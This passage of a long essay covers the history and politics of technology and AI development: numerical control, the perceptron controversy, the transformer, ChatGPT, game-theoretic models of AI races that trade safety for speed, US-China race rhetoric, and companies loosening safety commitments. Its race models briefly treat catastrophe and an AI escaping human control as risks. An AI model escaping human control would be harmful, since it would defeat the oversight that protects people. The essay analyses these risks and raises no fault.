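Noble argues that managers also preferred numerical control because it took control of production away from machinists, who could deliberately work slowly. General Electric had just been through the biggest strike in its history. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". Two managers in Connecticut told Noble that machine operators could not learn to write the programs. After he answered each of their reasons, they admitted that they did not want operators to do it.

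Noble also gives technical and economic reasons. The Air Force wanted complicated parts that required a machine to move along four or five axes, which neither a machinist nor a recording of a machinist's movements could do. Numerical control was also expected to save more money on labour and on the templates and fixtures that guided the cutting. Noble says he emphasises control over workers because other accounts usually leave it out, which is a fair reason to write about it but doesn't show that it determined the choice of technology. A company with no labour disputes would still have needed numerical control for the most difficult aircraft parts. His argument is stronger for simpler parts, which record-playback could make just as accurately, to within a thousandth of an inch.

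Noble developed the argument in his 1984 book *Forces of Production*, which divided reviewers. An obituary in the journal Technology and Culture, *David F. Noble* (2011), says the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but criticised its chronology and its neglect of economic explanations. The labour historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted.

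B. Kuttner, the president of a company in the industry, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops that made parts to order. In his experience, the machines worked well there only under a skilled machinist. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, which contradicts Kuttner's figure. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools. Noble had said that numerical control favoured large plants, but the equal shares suggest that by 1983 it no longer particularly did.

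The alternatives later returned. From the late 1960s the Norwegian company Trallfa sold robots that sprayed paint by repeating a human painter's movements. In the 1970s Japanese companies, including Fanuc, began selling computer controls cheap enough for small workshops. The Air Force probably brought numerical control forward by years and determined its early form in America. But machine tools would very likely have been automated anyway, since several firms were already automating them when the Air Force's programme began.

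### The perceptron controversy

The history of neural networks includes a similar dispute over which kind of AI deserved funding. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images. Its sensors sent signals through fixed connections to intermediate units, which sent signals to output units through connections whose strengths, or weights, the machine adjusted. An output unit fired if the weighted sum of its signals exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could perform a task, training would find one in a finite number of steps.

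The US Navy's research office paid for the perceptron project and announced it to the press. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved to reconstruct what followed.

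The perceptron's main critics were Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, and Seymour Papert. Both worked at MIT and favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. They began a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits around 1963 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Minsky told Olazaran that people were trying to get money for bigger machines that didn't seem to be going anywhere. Papert later admitted there had been "some hostility" behind the research.

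The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", a function that should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an output unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. It would have to satisfy

0 ≤ θ,  w₁ > θ,  w₂ > θ,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can help. Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem if it fires only when both inputs are on and then sends a strong negative signal to the output.

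Perceptrons did have intermediate units, so Minsky and Papert needed a more general result. They asked what a perceptron could do if each intermediate unit received signals from only a small part of the image. They proved that a perceptron could tell whether the number of active sensors was odd or even only if at least one unit was connected to all of them. To tell whether a figure was in one piece, it needed a unit whose number of connections grew with the size of the image. These proofs applied to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the machines to more layers would be sterile.

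Neural-network researchers already knew about many of the limits described in *Perceptrons*. One had used exclusive or as an example in 1961, and Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. His colleague David Block replied to the book that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so the same inability was hardly a failing in a model of human perception.

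By the time the book came out, two of the three main American groups had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several adjustable layers. It had more success applying its training method to antennas, and others used the method to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation, was running out of money by the mid-1960s. It hired one of Minsky's students and spent 18 months to two years persuading the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund a robot based on symbolic AI.

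Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. His main funder, the Navy's research office, typically gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. He never received a security clearance, because he had been in a peace movement during the Korean War. In the late 1960s, Congress demanded that military research have a direct military use. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak shortly before he died in a boating accident in 1971. Stephen Grossberg kept working on neural networks in the United States through the 1970s, as did Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

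In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to see Minsky and Papert's proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had become established and its researchers needed to justify their position. Papert mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert). Olazaran argues convincingly that the proofs did not justify abandoning the whole approach, but he goes too far when he says that technical superiority is only ever the result of a controversy and never its cause. His own interviews show that several groups got stuck on the same technical problem, and Widrow said that this was why he stopped. A lack of money and prestige made it harder to continue, but nobody yet had a good way to train the networks they wanted.

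The controversy probably delayed the success of neural networks but did not prevent it. If more people had worked on the problem in the 1970s, backpropagation might have become well known before 1986, and networks that could recognise handwriting might have come earlier too. The controversy probably delayed deep learning much less, because deep learning also had to wait for hardware. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that even chips built specially for large networks would have been unaffordable.

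### Governments as funders

Later public programmes also had a clearer effect on where AI research happened than on whether it succeeded. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government's science funders, who then cut their support. Research continued in the United States, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just begun his doctorate in Edinburgh, later moved there to find work.

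Governments failed to produce a breakthrough by choosing an approach in advance and funding it. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on computers designed for logical reasoning. It trained many researchers, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little demand for its machines. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion over a similar period. It funded useful work on parallel computers and self-driving vehicles but did not come close to the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for.

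A much smaller grant arguably achieved more. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a group led by Hinton that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military money. Two members of his Toronto laboratory built AlexNet with him in 2012. The grant helps explain why the best-known breakthrough came from Toronto, but without it somebody else would probably have trained a large network on graphics cards within a few years, since the Swiss team was already winning contests that way.

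### Google publishes the transformer

Fletcher and Khan use the term "leverage nodes" for decisions in which a small change had large effects later. Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 is an obvious candidate, since Google could have kept it secret, at least for a while. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had started holding back some important papers on generative AI for six months, so the company evidently came to see publication as a choice.

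Keeping the transformer secret would have delayed competitors somewhat. OpenAI released its first transformer language model, GPT-1, a year after the transformer paper appeared. But most of the components were already public. Bengio's group in Montreal had published a form of attention, the transformer's central operation, in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that also used attention and could process a whole training sentence at once. Their system still relied on convolution, which combines neighbouring words, so it was not quite an independent invention of the transformer. But it shows that another well-funded team had come close to solving the same problem.

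All eight of the transformer's inventors have since left Google, several to start AI companies, and they could also have taken the idea with them. The evidence suggests that secrecy would have delayed the general use of transformers by perhaps one to three years. That is a guess, but a delay of decades would have required Facebook and every other laboratory to miss a design they were close to finding. Publication probably had a larger effect on which companies succeeded, because it let OpenAI use Google's design to compete with Google, a much richer company.

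### OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT

The billion dollars that Drago mentions was a pledge, and OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Donations therefore helped fund OpenAI's work up to GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, but investors paid for most of what followed.

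The early money still mattered because it supported an unusual bet by OpenAI's researchers. They trained a model to predict text, without an obvious product in mind, and kept making it larger. Few investors would have paid for this in 2016. But Google had far more money and computing power, and its researchers were also training larger language models. In October 2019 they published T5, with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. They had seen GPT-2 by then, so T5 doesn't show when Google would have scaled up alone. However, Google had already published BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, in 2018. Without OpenAI, models like GPT-3 would probably have appeared a few years later and been harder for outsiders to use.

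The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 probably brought forward the arrival of a popular chatbot by months, because similar systems already existed. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, opened its chatbots to the public that September. Google announced its own rival within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Even without that release, someone would almost certainly have had a popular chatbot by the end of 2023.

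Those months helped make OpenAI the best-known AI company and persuaded its competitors to move faster. The release may also have influenced what people expect AI to look like. Fletcher and Khan stress that AI models embody choices about interfaces and business models. One such choice was to offer a text box where anyone could ask questions. Google could instead have introduced the same technology gradually, inside its search engine and email, and many people might not have thought of it as a separate product.

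These decisions don't seem to support Drago's claim that they brought general AI closer by decades. If publication saved up to three years, OpenAI's founding a few more and ChatGPT less than one, the total is well under a decade, even if none of the delays they prevented would have overlapped. This estimate could be too low if each success attracted funding that wouldn't have come otherwise. But graphics chips were getting cheaper throughout, which would have made the same experiments easier for others to run.

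### When leading scientists die

These estimates depend on imagining what other people would have done. Deaths offer better evidence because they remove particular people at times that have little to do with the state of their field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin started with about 13,000 leading American life scientists and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that finds related articles to define the narrow fields in which each had worked, then compared those fields, before and after the death, with the fields of similar scientists who had not died.

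After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the affected fields, while everyone else published about 8% more. The new papers by outsiders drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that they had actively kept people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge these scientists, and they were slower to enter a field if the scientist's collaborators remained a close group with influence over money or publication.

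This is good evidence that individuals affect what a field works on. It is also evidence that fields can do without them, because the total number of papers did not fall. Losing a leading scientist does more lasting harm to close collaborators. In an earlier study of 112 sudden or early deaths, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

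Neither study measures what would have happened if the scientists had never lived. Most of the scientists had already done their best-known work, and others could keep building on it. The results apply better to the perceptron controversy than to a first discovery. Minsky's standing may have discouraged people from working on neural networks even where he had no say over their funding.

### Consequences and excluded groups

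Langdon Winner (1993), in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, criticized constructivists for explaining in detail how a technology came about but showing little interest in what it does to people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A researcher who follows the people arguing over a design will miss those who never had a chance to argue. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* raises related doubts about how Pinch and Bijker identify groups and deal with conflict between them.

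Winner's example from 1980 was a mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, along with tougher tomatoes that it would not crush. The machine was only economical on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A history of the design would naturally concentrate on engineers, plant breeders and large growers, and would hardly mention farm workers, although few people had more at stake.

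The objection also applies to numerical control. Small workshops never saw record-playback, so they had no chance to reject it, and Parsons took care not to tell the union at his own factory about his invention. A researcher who studied only people who expressed a view of these machines could conclude that the relevant groups had reached agreement. Noble avoids this mistake because he begins with who had power over the decision. Researchers can fix the constructivist method by also studying people who were affected but didn't take part, but they then need a theory of who had power and why, which the method doesn't supply.

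### Close-up and long-run studies

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that constructivists mostly use methods from ethnography and sociology, which work well for reconstructing conversations and decisions but are poorly suited to explaining long-run patterns. Researchers who study individual decisions and those who study long-run patterns can both be right, as in his comparison with ripples and tides.

Explanations based on material limits and on human choice are easy to combine when they answer different questions. A dispute between cyclists can determine which bicycle people buy in 1885, while the speed of transport still rises over the century. The explanations are harder to combine when both claim to account for the same thing, such as why large language models appeared around 2020. Decisions can also affect the conditions under which people make later decisions, so comparing them to ripples that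 leave the tide unchanged can be misleading.

The importance of a decision depends on how long its effects last. Suppose that a decision moves a technology off the path it would otherwise have taken, and that a fraction ρ of the difference survives each year. After t years, ρᵗ of it is left. If ρ is 0.9, 35% remains after ten years and only 0.5% after fifty, so a historian will see that the choice mattered when looking at one decade but find no trace of it when looking at several centuries. If ρ is 1, as in complete lock-in, the whole difference remains permanently. Time scale therefore reconciles the two views only for decisions whose effects fade. The effects of rejecting neural networks faded after a few decades, while George Stephenson's railway gauge has lasted for almost two centuries.

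The two kinds of researcher also choose different things to study. Constructivists look for controversies, where people had real alternatives. People who study long-run trends tend to choose measures such as the number of transistors on a chip, which can keep rising under many different designs. Each choice favours the conclusion its users usually reach. Azoulay and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring hundreds of fields in the same way. A count of the papers in those fields would hardly show that their leaders had died, even though new people were publishing different ideas.

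Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a lot depends on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments, and that this was one reason he left academic research to advise the leaders of DeepMind. If he is right, a study's level of detail doesn't fully explain its conclusion about how much individuals matter. Two equally detailed studies could reach opposite conclusions if one covered an ordinary year and the other a crisis.

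## Military and commercial competition

A society or company that rejects a useful technology may later face a rival that adopted it. Allan Dafoe bases his explanation of long-run patterns in technology on this risk. His thesis, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is that military and economic competition selects the societies, and so the technologies, that survive.

When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it at first. Then one group adopts it and gains an advantage, such as better weapons or cheaper goods. It uses that advantage to take land, trade or customers from the others, who must either adopt the technology too or keep losing resources. The technology spreads in both cases. The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device only opens a door and compels nobody to enter. In response, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that competition forces people to enter.

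Selection works at several levels. A few people can start a new kind of art whenever they like, but they need money and some tolerance from others to spread it everywhere. A whole society also has to support itself economically and defend itself. Even a society that beats all its rivals may exhaust its environment. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Dafoe and two colleagues, extends the argument from technologies to the internal structure of states.

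Wars are rare, so the theory would explain little if groups changed only after losing one. Dafoe thinks much of the effect comes from anticipation. Aircraft engineers test wings in a wind tunnel because they know a bad wing would fail in flight. Similarly, a government that can imagine losing a war will copy a rival's weapons in peacetime.

Anticipation makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. A historian who studies one decision closely will find officials who believed in national greatness or free markets, and may reasonably conclude that those beliefs caused the decision. Both adoption and defeat also count as evidence for the theory. The best evidence against it would be a society that gave up an important military technology and still kept its position for a long time despite having strong neighbours.

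### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe chose Japan as an example of a society that had resisted competitive pressure. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese warlords used them in large numbers in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. In Dafoe's account, they restored a social order headed by the samurai, gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships to demand trade, and said he would come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in war.

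Historians dispute the part about guns. The popular version comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. David Howell, a historian of Japan, showed in 2009 that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to scare animals away from crops. Samurai schools also kept teaching gunnery. The shoguns controlled gun production, but the smiths in the village of Kunitomo, one of its main centres, kept their skills. Around 1819 one of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, studied a Dutch air gun and built an improved version.

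The Tokugawa therefore seem to have stopped improving guns without giving them up. They also had little need for better ones, because Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries after they crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638. This makes Japan a weaker example of a society defying competition, since it faced little. The case is still consistent with Dafoe's wider theory, under which we would expect slow improvement where nobody has a dangerous rival.

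Guns may also have mattered less than he implies. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compared sixteenth-century Japan with Europe to test whether gunpowder had caused the changes in warfare in both places. He attributed them more to stronger governments, which could raise and drill large infantry forces. If Morillo is right, a society that acquires a weapon without a strong government may gain little from it.

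The events around 1853 support Dafoe better, including his point about anticipation. In 1841, a gunnery expert, Takashima Shūhan, demonstrated Western artillery near the capital. Japanese officials learned that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, and in 1842 the shogunate relaxed its order to drive off foreign ships. By the early 1850s, the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon in a Western-style furnace. Some Japanese were already rearming when Perry's ships made further delay impossible, but they lacked steamships, heavy naval guns and the industry to build them, a much larger gap than a shortage of muskets.

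### When the pressure is strong

Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could safely fall so far behind only because it was an island. A state on the Asian steppe would have had to keep up with its neighbours or lose its land. The pressure to keep up depends on geographic protection, the size of the advantage a technology gives, whether anything else can do the same job, and whether rivals can use the technology.

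The size of the advantage determines how quickly a group must respond. If adopters' resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they need about 70 years to become twice as rich as a rival that started level. At 5%, they need 14. A government could easily overlook the slower-growing gap, but the faster one would open within one official's career. A substitute weakens the pressure, because a country that can't match a rival's battleships might defend itself with mines and submarines or rely on an ally. Steam warships put no pressure on Japan until foreign navies could bring them across an ocean and had a reason to.

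Wiblin also asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really chooses its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot, but added that politicians can still win support for a reform by claiming that the country is falling behind an adversary. The theory therefore applies more to air forces than to housing.

For AI, two of the conditions clearly hold. Distance gives little protection against software, and several companies can build leading models within months of each other. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The pressure to be first would be extreme if the first country to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything could dominate the others permanently. If AI is more like electricity, a country a year behind can buy or copy what it needs.

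### Trading safety for speed

Competition is more dangerous if developers can go faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

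Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so

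se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, the value at which the best possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the worst possible team taking none.

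| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the danger increases with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6.

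Adding teams can also reduce the risk. Suppose μ is 5, so capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

All these results depend on the assumptions that precautions slow a team down and that losing harms it. If customers or regulators rejected unsafe products, the careful team might win. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

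Another important assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk. A careful developer can then hope that a reckless one will ruin itself. This model seems reasonable for a company whose faulty product drives away its customers, but not for an AI that escapes human control.

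*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave when unsafe development puts only themselves at risk. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but each unsafe choice added to a risk that could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' general attitude to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind also contributed. Executives with lawyers, investors and more time to think might behave differently.

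### How much speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI companies. Its model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake.

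In the main scenario, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the racing companies chose to spend half their compute on research. The model's other motives, impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates, supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed to explain that much research, so the contest has to supply the rest. But real companies might go fast for reasons the model leaves out, such as thinking that a catastrophe is very unlikely. When the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is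 25%, the contest accounts for about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main scenario. The 44% and 65% are averages, because the result depends on whether the calculation removes the contest or the shared danger first.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. A company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that covers every company, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company published its findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because their teams learn how far apart they are, while in Gan's model sharing the findings closes the gap. Real open releases close the gap only partly, because they come late and companies keep some research private.

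### Races that start by mistake

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to hold back if the other did too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race for it makes war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely, so a state that puts its survival first should want to avoid one.

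Suppose that each side gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, then holding back is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. Two governments that are each 60% sure of the other will therefore race, although both would have preferred not to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy and so makes public debate harder. Secrecy would make it harder for the two governments to reassure each other as well.

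Governments have started arms races because they were wrong about a rival. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In one, many American experts in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and they pushed for a rapid build-up. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviets were ahead, but the people in charge disregarded them.

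The other case is the atomic bomb. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany's leaders had decided against a major effort in June 1942, because they expected a bomb to take three or four years and needed the resources elsewhere. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the Allied scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew in 1942. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build a bomb without American secrets to steal.

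Both cases complicate Dafoe's theory. If competition works mainly through anticipation, a government responds to its own estimate of a rival, which may be wrong. Such errors might average out over several centuries, but a single error can change when a particular technology arrives by years, and it can also create the race that people feared. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed as much to this as the American build-up did.

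Mistakes of this kind may be easier to make about AI, because nobody can count AI models in satellite images. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fairly easily fake an advance in AI, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match it.

### The United States and China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks something similar has already happened. He calls the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage through AI a "dangerous fiction". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, sets out their argument that American companies promoted the idea because it helped them and that it misrepresents what China's government is trying to do.

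There is plenty of evidence that the claim of a race with China has helped AI companies and their investors. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the government's AI Action Plan, and gave competition with it as a reason to loosen copyright rules. The claim may still be true, which depends mostly on what China has been doing.

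China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. According to Transformer, the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state AGI project would need. Published plans could omit a secret project, but one of that size would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips and would be difficult to hide.

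Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. But Chinese companies have much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The American government uses the language of a race more than the Chinese government does. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Lawfare objects that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. American policy has often looked more like a contest for customers than a race to AGI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promotes American exports and rejects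 global governance. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China. He probably would not have agreed if he thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the others.

In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), written for an advocacy group friendly to the administration. This is far from an agreement, but it suggests that neither leader sees the rivalry as a pure prisoner's dilemma.

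Until recently, military spending on AI didn't fit the term "arms race" well. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applied a standard definition, in which at least two countries increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other, and found that military AI was nowhere near meeting it. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still only about 0.2% of its total budget. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a wider category that includes drones. That is much closer to what people usually mean by an arms race, though China doesn't publish the figures needed for a proper comparison.

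The most intense competition is probably between American companies. In December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. No Chinese company had forced that decision. If American companies are mainly racing each other, relaxing US rules to beat China may speed up their race without giving the United States much of an advantage.

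Describing AI development as a race can also change what people will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that a supposed arms race has led AI companies and some AI safety organisations to favour looser limits on risk. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Experts disagree about how dangerous racing itself is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the uncertain period before anyone has AGI.

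### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their defence work.

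Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

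Anthropic kept to its limits, and it could afford to. Its annualised revenue was about $14 billion at the height of the dispute, so the contract was a small part of its business, although the designation also threatened its sales to contractors. When it went public in November, it was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A small company with one large military customer would have found the same decision much harder.

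The government also had a substitute in OpenAI, which announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it ruled out the same uses, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes, and after criticism it added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans. This is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts. One supplier can refuse and survive, but its refusal does little to keep the technology from the military if another supplier is ready to replace it. However, much of the pressure on Anthropic came from the government using its legal powers against the company, so the case isn't a pure test of competition.

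### Safety commitments and competitors

Several companies have changed their rules and given competition as a reason. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

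In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling its most dangerous models. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

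In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its narrower new commitment is to consider delaying development if it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of measuring the risks.

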